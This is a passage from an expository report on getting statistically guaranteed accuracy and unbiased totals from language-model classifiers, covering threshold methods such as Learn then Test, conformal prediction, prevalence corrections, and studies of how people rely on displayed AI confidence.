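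Rafe and Das therefore set a target for the precision of the flags. They rank the flagged accounts by probability and accept as many from the top as they can while keeping precision at 90% or more. People read the remaining flags:

review budget = 1 − largest share of flags that can be accepted at the target precision

To measure precision, three trained people labelled 400 accounts, which gave 2,416 usable judgements. The researchers chose each cutoff on half of the accounts and checked it on the other half. These are some of the results:

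| Factor | Precision of all flags | Sensitivity | Flags a person must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 93% | 100% | 0% |
| Vehicle defect | 96% | 54% | 0% |
| Medical episode | 78% | 91% | 14% |
| No seat belt | 29% | 100% | 64% |
| Intentional act | 33% | 100% | 68% |
| Wrong-way driving | 42% | 68% | 72% |
| All 16 factors together | 90% | 91% | 0.8% |

The 0.8% in the last row is misleading if an agency cares about precision for each factor. The flags for all factors combined already had a precision of 90%, mostly because Jev was very good at common factors such as hit-and-run, so almost none needed review. An agency that followed this figure would accept flags for wrong-way driving even though more than half of them were incorrect. If the agency set a separate target for wrong-way driving, the published rates imply that people would have to read about 5,700 accounts a year for that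 factor alone.

The budget also excludes missed cases. The flags for vehicle defects need no review, yet Jev missed nearly half of the accounts that mentioned one. To find those, the agency would have to read some unflagged accounts or use another model. Two general-purpose language models were given the same accounts and definitions, and at least one identified vehicle defects almost perfectly.

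The results give no reliable evidence that simply raising the threshold for the weak factors would help. For seat belts, a threshold of about 0.75 instead of 0.5 seemed to nearly double a score that combines precision and sensitivity, from 0.45 to 0.87. But the labelled accounts contained only five real cases, and Rafe and Das concluded that the new threshold fitted noise. For wrong-way driving, which had 21 real cases, thresholds chosen on half of the accounts did slightly worse on the other half than the original 0.5.

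### Why a threshold can fail after a good test

Suppose an office wants the labels it accepts without review to be at least 95% accurate. If it lowers the confidence threshold for as long as the accepted labels in a labelled sample stay at least 95% accurate, it will stop where the sample accuracy is just above 95%. The true accuracy there is about as likely to be below 95% as above it. The office has also tried many thresholds and kept the one that let it accept the most files while meeting the target, which favours thresholds whose sample accuracy is higher than their true accuracy by chance.

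A sample can contain no errors by luck, even if the true accuracy is lower than the office wants to claim. Suppose the office fixes one threshold in advance, and all *n* labels accepted in the sample are correct. If the true accuracy were 95%, the probability of this would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 labels and 4.8% for 59. The office therefore needs at least 59 accepted labels, all correct, to claim an accuracy of at least 95% with 95% confidence. "95% confidence" means that an office whose true accuracy was below 95% would pass this test at most 5% of the time.

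One error raises the requirement to 93 labels, and two errors raise it to 124. To claim 99% accuracy, the office needs 299 labels with no errors. These numbers count only accepted labels. If 40% of the files pass the threshold, the office must label about 150 randomly chosen files to get 59 accepted ones.

Other bounds can be much looser. Islam and colleagues used a general formula that adds √(log(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)) to the observed error rate, where *δ* is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. With *δ* = 0.05 and 191 nodules in each test group, the formula adds 8.9 percentage points, which raised the average observed error of 13.1% to an upper limit of 21.9%. This limit holds only if the threshold is fixed beforehand, but they chose theirs after looking at the pooled results from all the groups.

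### Learn then Test

An office rarely knows in advance which threshold to test. Learn then Test, which Brom and Weigang credit to Angelopoulos and colleagues, lets it try several without losing the guarantee. In the version they used, it works as follows:

1. Choose the accuracy to promise, such as 95%, and the acceptable risk *δ* of breaking that promise, such as 5%.
2. List the candidate thresholds from highest to lowest, before looking at the labelled sample.
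3. At the highest threshold, count the accepted labels and how many are right. Calculate the probability of getting at least that many right if the true accuracy were exactly 95%.
4. If this probability is at most *δ*, the threshold passes, and the office tests the next one down. It stops at the first failure.
5. Use the last threshold that passed.

The office skips any threshold that accepts too few labels to pass even if all are right, which means fewer than 59 in this example. Here is an invented sample of 500 labelled files:

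| Threshold | Labels accepted | Right | Share right | Probability if true accuracy were 95% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0.006 | Pass |
| 0.95 | 200 | 196 | 98% | 0.026 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 300 | 288 | 96% | 0.26 | Fail |
| 0.80 | 400 | 380 | 95% | 0.56 | Not tested |

Learn then Test sets the threshold at 0.95 and accepts 40% of the files. The obvious method would have set it at 0.80 and accepted 80%, with no protection against a sample that happened to contain few errors.

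The fixed order makes repeated testing safe. The office can end up with a threshold whose true accuracy is below 95% only if the first such threshold on the list passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the office instead tested every threshold and took the lowest one that passed, any of the bad thresholds could pass by luck, so the risk of choosing one could exceed 5%.

The guarantee is that, for at least 95% of the samples an office might draw, the labels accepted at the chosen threshold will be at least 95% accurate. This assumes that the office draws its sample at random from the same population as the files the classifier will later handle. The guarantee covers the accepted files as a whole, so accuracy could be lower for translated files or for positive ones. It also sets no minimum share of files to be accepted, and if no threshold passes, every file goes to a person.

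### Conformal prediction sets

A conformal prediction set is a list of labels that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. It suits tasks with several categories, because a person can often finish the job quickly if the list is short. The common "split" version takes three steps:

1. For each case in a labelled sample of size *n*, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label. A high score means that the classifier found the right answer unlikely.
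2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cutoff is the score at position (*n* + 1) × 0.90, rounded up.
3. For a new case, list every label whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 labelled cases, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.88, the list includes every label with a probability of at least 0.12. For the customer whose Stripe account wouldn't connect, Jev gave "technical" 0.840, "billing" 0.159 and "sales" 0.001. The list would contain "technical" and "billing", and a person would choose between them.

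The method works even if the probabilities are badly calibrated, although the lists will then be longer. If the new case comes from the same population as the sample, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the right label is on the list.

The 90% is an average over all cases and over all the samples an office might have drawn. With only 99 labelled cases, the true figure for one office could easily be a few points lower. More seriously, the average can hide a complete failure on rare cases. If 2% of files are positive, lists that always omit "positive" still contain the right label 98% of the time. An office can prevent this by calculating a separate cutoff for "positive" from files known to be positive, but it needs enough of those files.

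The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the lists that contain just one label. An office that accepts all of these without review can't assume that 90% are right, because longer lists may be raising the average. To get a guarantee about accepted labels, it needs a method like Learn then Test.

Brom and Weigang show that confidence thresholds can fail when the text doesn't contain enough information. They gave models only the text of political claims and asked them to predict how fact-checkers had rated each one on a six-level scale. No threshold could guarantee 90% accuracy, and even among the 20 answers Jev was most confident about, only 45% were right. Conformal sets included the right rating about 90% of the time, but they contained around four of the six ratings on average, too many to be much help. When the models only had to predict whether a claim was on the true or false side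 of the scale, they were right on at least 95% of the 100 claims they were most confident about.

### How well the promises held

The main experiment in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (December 2026) compared the obvious method with Learn then Test in 190 evaluations, each combining a model, a set of cases and a promised accuracy. Brom and Weigang treated the labelled cases as the population and drew thousands of random samples from them. They used each sample to set a threshold, then measured the true accuracy of the accepted labels in the population. They counted a promise as broken if accuracy fell below the promised level in clearly more than 5% of the samples.

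The obvious method broke the promise in 147 of the 190 evaluations, and Learn then Test in none. The averages show what the protection costs:

| Model | Evaluations | Obvious method: samples that failed | Cases accepted per 1,000 | Learn then Test: samples that failed | Cases accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 29% | 659 | 1.2% | 478 |
| Laya, as released | 82 | 48% | 277 | 1.0% | 89 |
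| Laya, trained on the task | 90 | 32% | 737 | 1.7% | 652 |

The guarantee reduces the number of accepted cases by about a ninth for the model trained on the task and by two thirds for the weakest model. Part of the method's good record comes from samples in which no threshold passes, because the method then accepts no cases and is counted as meeting the guarantee.

A third rule set a similar lower limit on the accuracy at every threshold and chose the lowest threshold that met the target, wherever it was on the list. On average, it accepted more cases than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and fewer in none. It has no formal guarantee, and it broke the promise in one evaluation, with inconclusive results in six others. An office might reasonably prefer this rule if it is willing to take a slightly higher risk of a broken promise in exchange for fewer reviews.

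The samples in these evaluations came from the same population on which the promise was checked, which offices can't count on. Brom and Weigang next used the same kind of samples but checked the thresholds on about 3,000 new requests from the same collection in each of two languages. The careful rules' promises held again in four of six cases but failed in the other two, including for Learn then Test. The trained version of Laya was 97.5% accurate on the original requests and 96.5% on the new ones. Because of that one-point drop, accuracy among accepted labels fell below the promised 99% in 30% of samples.

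### Other languages, typing errors and drift

The same collection contains each request in 52 combinations of language and region. Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev on English requests, with a guarantee of 95%, and applied it to the other 51 combinations. The guarantee held in eight of them. Jev's calibration error was low in all 51, at most 0.030, so checking calibration alone would not have revealed the failures.

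In English, Jev was 96.2% accurate on the requests it accepted, only 1.2 points above the promised 95%, so it missed the promised level wherever its accuracy fell by 1.2 points or more. This margin is worth calculating for any office, because it shows how much accuracy the classifier can lose before it falls short. A stricter threshold would widen the margin but send more cases to people.

Setting a new threshold in each language helped. For Laya as released, the Learn then Test method then met the guarantee in 35 of the 51 languages, but it typically accepted only about 45 requests in 1,000.

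Ordinary typing errors caused similar problems. The researchers set thresholds on clean text, then added typos, and in some versions also swapped words and removed accents and punctuation. Jev's accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but its 95% guarantee failed in 9 of 12 conditions. The guarantee for the trained version of Laya failed in 11 of 12.

Typos can change even answers that a model gives with high confidence. In a separate test, a program searched for the most damaging typo in each of 200 Portuguese requests, and a single typo changed the trained Laya's answer in 27.5% of them. Among the answers that typos eventually changed, the median probability before any typo was added was 0.9999. Training Laya on text with added errors recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise in Portuguese, without making it detectably worse on clean text. An office whose caseworkers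 type notes in a hurry should set its threshold using the notes as written, not a tidied copy.

Cases can also change after the office has set its threshold. Brom and Weigang simulated streams of 9,000 requests with a change partway through. In one version, new kinds of request appeared. In another, two pairs of purposes swapped labels, as might happen if an office redefined its categories. The simulation supplied the right answer for every deferred request and for a random 5% of the accepted ones. The table shows how often accuracy among accepted requests was below the promised 95% after the change, in windows of 500 requests:

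| Response to the change | New kinds of request | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Retrain the model every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% |
| Set a new threshold in every window with Learn then Test | 37% | 21% |

Before running the experiment, the researchers predicted that a more elaborate system, which retrained the model only when accuracy seemed to have dropped, would do best. It did not, and its accuracy was below the promised level in 86% and 93% of the windows. Setting a new threshold worked better mainly because it sent far more requests to people, needing answers for 302 of every 1,000 requests in the first version and 572 in the second. A follow-up method that corrected the probabilities in each confidence range and quickly discounted old answers did about as well or better, with accuracy below the promised level in 26% and 22% of the windows.

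When the change did no harm, as with a switch from Portuguese to English that barely affected the model's accuracy on accepted requests, the guarantee was met in 97% of windows without any adjustments.

To notice harmful changes, an office has to keep checking some of the labels it accepts. People already label the deferred files, but those files are harder than the accepted ones and the model makes more errors on them, so they can't replace this check. A random 5% sample of 500 accepted files gives only 25 labels. If accuracy falls from 97% to 93%, the expected number of errors among those 25 rises from 0.75 to 1.75, which nobody would notice in one batch. The office can check a larger share for a while after any change it knows about, such as a new form or a new group of clients.

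## Estimating totals and trends from imperfect classifications

Many decisions depend on a total rather than on any one file. A state that funds opioid treatment wants to know how many parents need it, whether the number is rising, and whether it differs between counties. Counting a classifier's flags can give the wrong total, because false flags and missed cases usually don't cancel out. In the office with 10,000 files, 200 (2%) are positive, but the classifier flags 670 (6.7%) because it misses 20 positive files and wrongly flags 490 others. For this classifier, the two kinds of error would cancel only if a third of the files were positive.

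Counting flags also distorts trends. If prevalence doubled from 2% to 4%, the flag rate would rise from 6.7% to 8.4%, so the doubling would look like an increase of about 25%.

### Correcting a count with known error rates

The flag rate is made up of correct flags and false ones:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978:

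prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the office, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which is correct.

In practice, the office has only estimates of the two error rates, and when positives are rare the result depends heavily on specificity. If the office assumed a specificity of 96%, the formula would give a prevalence of 3.1%. At 94% it would give 0.8%, and at 93% the result would be negative. Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 90% to 80% would raise the result only from 2.0% to 2.3%. To measure a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point, the office would need about 1,800 negative files with trustworthy labels.

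The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same from year to year. Suppose a new intake form includes a question about all prescribed medicines, and specificity drops from 95% to 93%. With prevalence still at 2%, the flag rate would rise to 8.7%. The formula with the old error rates would then give a prevalence of 4.3%, and the state would wrongly conclude that opioid misuse had more than doubled.

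A new model or prompt can cause a much larger jump. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* found that small design choices, such as prompt wording or model choice, moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points. An office that changes its classifier should therefore run the new one on earlier years' files before drawing a trend line.

### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The office draws a random sample of its files, has experts label them, and measures how far the classifier's flag rate is from the true rate in that sample. It then subtracts this average error from the flag rate in the rest of the files:

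estimate = share flagged among unlabelled files − average of (*ŷ* − *y*) in the labelled sample

The classifier's label is *ŷ* and the expert's is *y*, each 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Suppose the classifier flags 6.7% of the 9,500 unlabelled files. Among 500 labelled files, it flags 33 and the experts find 10 positives. The average of *ŷ* − *y* is therefore 23/500, or 4.6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 6.7% gives an estimate that 2.1% of the files are positive.

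With *n* unlabelled and *m* labelled files, the variance of this estimate is:

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*e* − *b*²)/*m*

where *p* is the flag rate, *e* the share of all files that the classifier gets wrong, and *b* its average error. The first term is tiny when there are thousands of unlabelled files, so precision depends mostly on the number of labelled files and on how often the classifier is wrong.

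Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two corrections in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using one model's verdicts to estimate how often another model's answers are good. They proved that, in large samples, PPI has a strictly smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. PPI also did better in their simulations with smaller samples.

They also examined a tuned version that multiplies the classifier's contribution by a number *λ*:

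estimate = share positive in the labelled sample + *λ* × (share flagged among unlabelled files − share flagged in the labelled sample)

With *λ* = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with *λ* = 0 it ignores the classifier. For yes/no labels, Chen and colleagues showed that the best *λ* gives the smallest variance achievable in large samples without further assumptions. Their formulas give these approximate 95% margins of error for 500 labelled and 9,500 unlabelled files, in percentage points:

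| Method | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.3 | ±2.6 |
| PPI | ±2.0 | ±2.3 |
| PPI with the best *λ* | ±1.1 | ±2.1 |
| The 500 expert labels alone | ±1.2 | ±3.5 |

At 20% prevalence the classifier is very useful, since tuned PPI is as precise as nearly 1,400 expert labels alone. At 2% it adds little, and both untuned corrections are worse than using the expert labels alone. The classifier is wrong on 5.1% of files, and estimating that error rate takes more labels than estimating the 2% prevalence directly. The margins at 2% are rough, because a sample of 500 contains only about ten positives.

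Rogan-Gladen still has one advantage over PPI, which is that an office can reuse last year's labelled files if prevalence changes but sensitivity and specificity don't. PPI needs a fresh random sample from the files it describes. For example, with a new flag rate of 8.4%, Rogan-Gladen gives the correct prevalence of 4.0%, while subtracting last year's average error of 4.7 points gives 3.7%.

### When errors differ between groups

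Comparisons between counties can be wrong even when the total for the state is correct. Suppose prevalence is 2% in each of two counties, but caseworkers in one of them paste a standard paragraph about medicines into every file, which lowers specificity there from 95% to 92%. The classifier flags 9.6% of files in that county and 6.7% in the other, and the difference is due entirely to the pasted paragraph.

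In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated this problem for a drug trial. Three imaginary labellers marked whether each of 10,000 patient records mentioned a side effect. A regression then estimated the drug's effect. The true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale, meaning that the drug multiplied the odds of a side effect by about 2.7.

| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
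| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in patients on the drug, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in patients on the drug, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Random errors pulled the estimate toward zero. The second labeller was far more accurate but made the drug look much safer than it was, and the third made it look more dangerous.

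Yang and Wang found similar results with real models. In a trial of a reading programme, the estimated effect was 0.44 when people graded the pupils' essays, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when each of eight language models graded the same essays. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the closest estimate. In a study of Russian state television, some models reversed the finding about how the broadcaster treated officials.

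Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Wang and Li (2026) credit to Egami and colleagues in *Beyond Hard Labels*, corrects for errors like these. It replaces each file's label with an adjusted value before the regression:

adjusted value = *g* + (*S*/*π*) × (*y* − *g*)

Here *g* is a prediction based on the classifier's label, *S* is 1 if an expert labelled the file and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the probability that the office chooses the file for expert labelling. If the office labels 500 of its 10,000 files at random, *π* is 0.05 and 1/*π* is 20. If *g* is the classifier's label itself, a flagged file that the expert doesn't check has the value 1. A file that the expert finds was wrongly flagged has the value 1 − 20 = −19, and a missed case that the expert finds has the value 20.

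These values look absurd for single files because each checked error represents 20 errors in the full set. On average, the sample will contain 24.5 of the 490 false flags and one of the 20 misses, so the adjusted values add up to 670 − 490 + 20 = 200. If most of the false flags come from one county, most of the large negative values will too, so the correction also removes the false gap between the counties on average.

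If *g* is the classifier's label, the method is a form of PPI. DSL instead learns *g* from the labelled files, using the classifier's output and other facts about each case, such as its county. A poor *g* makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The office may label some kinds of file more often than others, as long as every file has a known, nonzero probability of selection. The method can't correct the experts' mistakes.

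### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much uncorrected labels matter in practice. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets with 18 models, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another, such as whether UK Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

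For each hypothesis, one study compared the result from the model's labels with the result from human labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or showed one in the opposite direction. The study calculated separate error rates for hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels, then averaged the two. The average was about 31% for the best models, 50% for the smallest, and 53% for labels assigned at random.

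GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. When it got the direction right, its estimate of the size was still off by 41% on average.

On one task, some combinations of model and prompt led to wrong conclusions half the time, despite scoring 93% on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. For several models and tasks, the conclusions were worse than random errors at the same F1 would have produced, which suggests that the models' errors were related to the groups being compared.

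The definition of a wrong conclusion is strict. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong even if the two estimates hardly differ. Error rates were highest near the usual cutoff of 0.05, approaching 70%, but they remained substantial well away from it, so borderline cases explain only part of the result. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed.

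A dishonest analyst can also choose a model and prompt that give the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one of the tested combinations produced a significant one. As a defence, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that analysts publish their prompt and settings in advance, then run them on the next suitable model to be released.

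One test estimated the share of AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, when the true share was presumably zero. Across 20 models, 74% of the settings that had produced a false result on one model did not do so on the next, but about a quarter did. A state agency under pressure to show a fall in drug use could adopt the same rule, or at least fix its prompt before anyone sees the totals.

Baumann and colleagues tested models from the generation of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and limited replies to 20 tokens, too few for written reasoning. Later studies with newer models have different designs but still find that the choice of model can change the conclusion. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had inexpensive models from seven developers score 1,946 company earnings calls. The estimated relation between climate risk and share returns was negative with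 some models and positive with others, and only the estimate from Qwen's scores was statistically significant. For sentiment, the direction was the same with all seven models. Newer frontier models disagreed less, but still substantially.

Averaging the seven models' scores made the ranking of calls reliable, by a demanding standard, for ten of 13 measures, but made the level of the scores reliable for only five. An office that wants a total needs the level to be right, so averaging several models helps less with totals than with rankings.

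Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) report more favourable results in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three researchers independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same instructions as 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that also divided the researchers, and clearer instructions reduced disagreement within both groups.

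Some of the wrong conclusions that Baumann and colleagues attribute to models may come from ambiguous definitions, and a second team of human labellers might have reached different conclusions too. But a high rate of agreement doesn't show that the remaining disagreements are spread evenly across the groups. Baumann and colleagues found no relation between how well human labellers agreed on a task and how often model labels led to wrong conclusions on it.

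Expert labels reduce the problem. In the same study, 100 human labels used alone produced false differences in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 38% for uncorrected model labels, with or without some human labels mixed in. DSL and a related method also greatly reduced false differences but missed real ones much more often, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used the models. This fits the 2% column of the table above, where an untuned correction is worse than expert labels alone.

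Better predictions can recover some of the precision lost when correcting for bias. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, confirmed on three datasets, using models that included GPT-5.5, that the choice of model could reverse the sign of an estimate. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) removed the bias but widened the intervals. Combining labels from several open models before the correction narrowed them again.

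### Adding up probabilities instead of labels

An office can often estimate a total more accurately by adding up the classifier's probabilities than by counting flags. If the probabilities are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of positives. In the office with 10,000 files, counting flags gives 670, while adding a probability of 0.27 for each flagged file and 0.002 for each of the others gives about 200. A change in the files can make the probabilities miscalibrated, and the sum inaccurate, without any visible sign.

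Wang and Li tested whether probabilities also help in regressions. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B assign a probability to each category for every text in collections of news sentences, online comments and protest reports. They then ran regressions using either the full probabilities or only the most likely category from the same reply, and measured how far the results were from those based on human labels for every text.

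The probabilities did better in only five of nine comparisons without correction, but in all nine after correction with a few hundred human labels. The typical error was 3% to 21% smaller with the PPI-style correction and 1% to 4% smaller with DSL. DSL probably gains less because it already uses the labelled texts to estimate how reliable each category is.

For Qwen3-32B on news sentences, the PPI-style correction had a typical error of 9.8 percentage points using the model's probabilities and 12.4 using its categories. Human labels alone gave 12.35, so the model helped in this case only because Wang and Li had kept its probabilities. An office can store such probabilities at almost no cost.

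Correction did not always bring the estimate closer to the truth. On the protest reports, every uncorrected regression had a smaller typical error than every corrected one, because the models' bias was smaller than the noise from correcting with 450 human labels. An office can't know whether this is true of its own files without labelling some of them, and the margin of error on an uncorrected estimate does not account for bias.

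### Estimates without verified labels

Sometimes an office has no trustworthy labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) presents a method that instead needs at least three imperfect labels for each case, which could come from different language models.

Three models can label a file yes or no in eight patterns. The shares of files with each pattern add up to 1, so they provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and each model's sensitivity and specificity. The seven numbers determine all seven unknowns if the models' errors are independent given the true label and each model is better than guessing. Two models would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

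Because models tend to make the same mistakes, Egami and Shin relax the assumption of independent errors. Their method lets error rates vary from text to text and assumes that measured features of the text account for any errors the models share. These features include length, language and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. The method then corrects the regression for the estimated error rates. It gave valid intervals in their simulations and did well on real data where this weaker assumption held only approximately.

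If the measured features don't account for the shared errors, the method can fail badly. For example, if three models all flag the same 670 of the 10,000 files, their labels look exactly like those of three perfect models in an office where prevalence is 6.7%, so the labels provide no evidence that the true prevalence is 2%.

The overlap between models' errors can be large. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared pairs of language models on a set of politicians' tweets. Of the tweets that at least one model in a pair got wrong, both models got an average of 52% wrong, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. Text features might explain much of this overlap, but their effect would have to be large. An older kind of model, trained on labelled examples, correctly labelled 182 of the 298 tweets that all five language models got wrong, so adding a different kind of model can help.

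Egami and Shin recommend using different families of models and randomly varying the prompts. With four or more labels per case, an office can also test whether the assumption fits the data, although the test would not detect a fourth model that made the same mistakes as the other three.

A small random sample of expert labels is a better check. If the method's prevalence estimate of 6.7% were correct, an expert who read 100 random files would find two or fewer positives only about 3% of the time, so finding two would be a strong sign that the models share errors.

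## How people respond to displayed uncertainty

An official who reads "opioids: Present, 80%" can err by accepting the label when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance, or by rejecting it when it is right, which they call under-reliance. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini call these errors misuse and disuse, and describe them as a critical barrier to using AI second opinions in medical diagnosis.

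The official can't see which labels are wrong, so software can only show information that helps them guess, such as the tool's overall accuracy, a probability for each case, a word like "likely", highlighting on doubtful parts, the tool's record on similar cases, or a general warning. Experiments on these formats often produce conflicting results, partly because they measure different things.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

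If the tool is right on a share *a* of the files, the accuracy of the officials' final decisions on a yes/no question is:

accuracy = *a* × (share of right labels accepted) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong labels overruled)

Suppose the tool is right on 90% of files. Officials who accept every label will also be right on 90%. Officials who overrule half of the wrong labels, but also 5% of the right ones, will be right on 90.5%, so the two groups have almost the same accuracy even though only the second catches any errors. If the second group overruled 10% of the right labels instead of 5%, its accuracy would fall to 86%, lower than if it had accepted every label.

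Agreement with the tool is a poor measure of reliance, because the official might have reached the same answer alone. Some researchers therefore ask people for their own answer before showing them the tool's, and count how often they switch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such studies, lists this "switch fraction" as a separate measure from agreement and accuracy.

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, and it may not match what people do. People can also notice an error without changing their decision. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings about as often after seeing an error (21%) as after seeing a correct output (17%). The revisions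 alone would not have shown that the experts could partly distinguish errors from correct outputs.

### Overall accuracy, confidence and similar cases

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several formats on the same task. In the study, 272 people in the US judged whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 from a table of facts such as age, education and working hours. After ten practice rounds, each person made 40 judgements for a bonus and learned after each one whether it was right.

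One of the five groups had no help. The other four saw predictions from a random forest, an older kind of classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The first of these four saw only the predictions. The second was also told that the AI was right 80% of the time, and the third was also shown the AI's confidence in each prediction. For the fourth, the researchers trained a separate decision tree to group people by how often the AI was wrong about them, and displayed the AI's accuracy for "similar individuals".

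The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose four errors for which the displayed confidence was suitably low and four for which it was misleadingly high. The odds below are relative to the group that saw only the prediction:

| What people saw | Accuracy | Odds of following a right prediction | Odds of following a low-confidence error | Odds of following a high-confidence error |
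|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plus overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Plus confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Plus accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Stating the overall accuracy did not significantly improve decisions. This makes sense, because showing the same 80% beside every prediction can't help people choose which ones to reject. The two figures that varied from case to case did improve decisions, mainly by making people follow correct predictions more often. They also made people reject more of the low-confidence errors but fewer of the high-confidence ones, so how often people followed wrong predictions overall did not change significantly.

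The balance would be worse for a model that assigns high confidence to most of its errors. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol assigned a confidence of at least 0.9 to 69% of its errors, compared with the 50% that Behzad and colleagues chose.

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) describe this experiment for physicians. They recommend showing accuracy on similar past cases, which they call "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original results don't support that claim, because people who saw this accuracy figure followed confident errors more often than people who saw only the prediction. They followed them less often than people who saw the confidence score, but Behzad and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant.

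The recommendation may still be sensible, since the format did better than no AI. But with about 50 people per group, its 2.5-point advantage over the bare prediction could be due to chance. The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes, so the experiment is weak evidence about doctors.

### When the displayed confidence misleads

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice marked as high, medium or low confidence and could change their answers. The advice came from a script that was right on half of the puzzles. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was marked high confidence and wrong advice low confidence, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed.

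Most people who started with a wrong answer corrected it when the right advice was labeled high-confidence, but most did not when it was labeled low-confidence.

The helpful labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call "well-calibrated", were better than calibration alone could make them. A calibrated classifier is wrong in a fifth of the cases where it gives a confidence of 0.8, and the experiment would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to a best case than to what an office should expect from recalibrating its classifier.

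People can learn to allow for a consistent distortion if they get feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had more dots and its confidence. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so the confidence was the only useful clue to whether the AI was "correct". The participants judged this 50 times and saw the result each time. Here is how often they were right:

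| Displayed confidence | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: higher when the AI was wrong | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the study, people handled overconfidence and underconfidence about as well as confidence that wasn't shifted. Reversed confidence was much harder, and 44% of the people who saw it never learned to use it well.

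Li and Steyvers modeled this learning with the formula used in Platt scaling. In their model, a person judges how likely the AI is to be right by multiplying the log-odds of the displayed confidence by *w* and adding *b*. After each result, the person adjusts *w* and *b* in proportion to the difference between the result (1 or 0) and the probability they had inferred. On average, people started with *w* = 0.69 and *b* = 0.60. With these values, they initially trusted low-confidence answers more than the displayed numbers warranted, taking 50% to mean about 65% and 10% to mean about 29%.

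Officials rarely get feedback this quickly, and often get none on labels they accept. The confidence scores in the experiment were also far more informative than most real ones, since an ideal observer could have used them to judge 97% of the answers correctly. Recalibrating the numbers in software before anyone sees them is easier than making every official learn the correction.

### Explanations compared with probabilities

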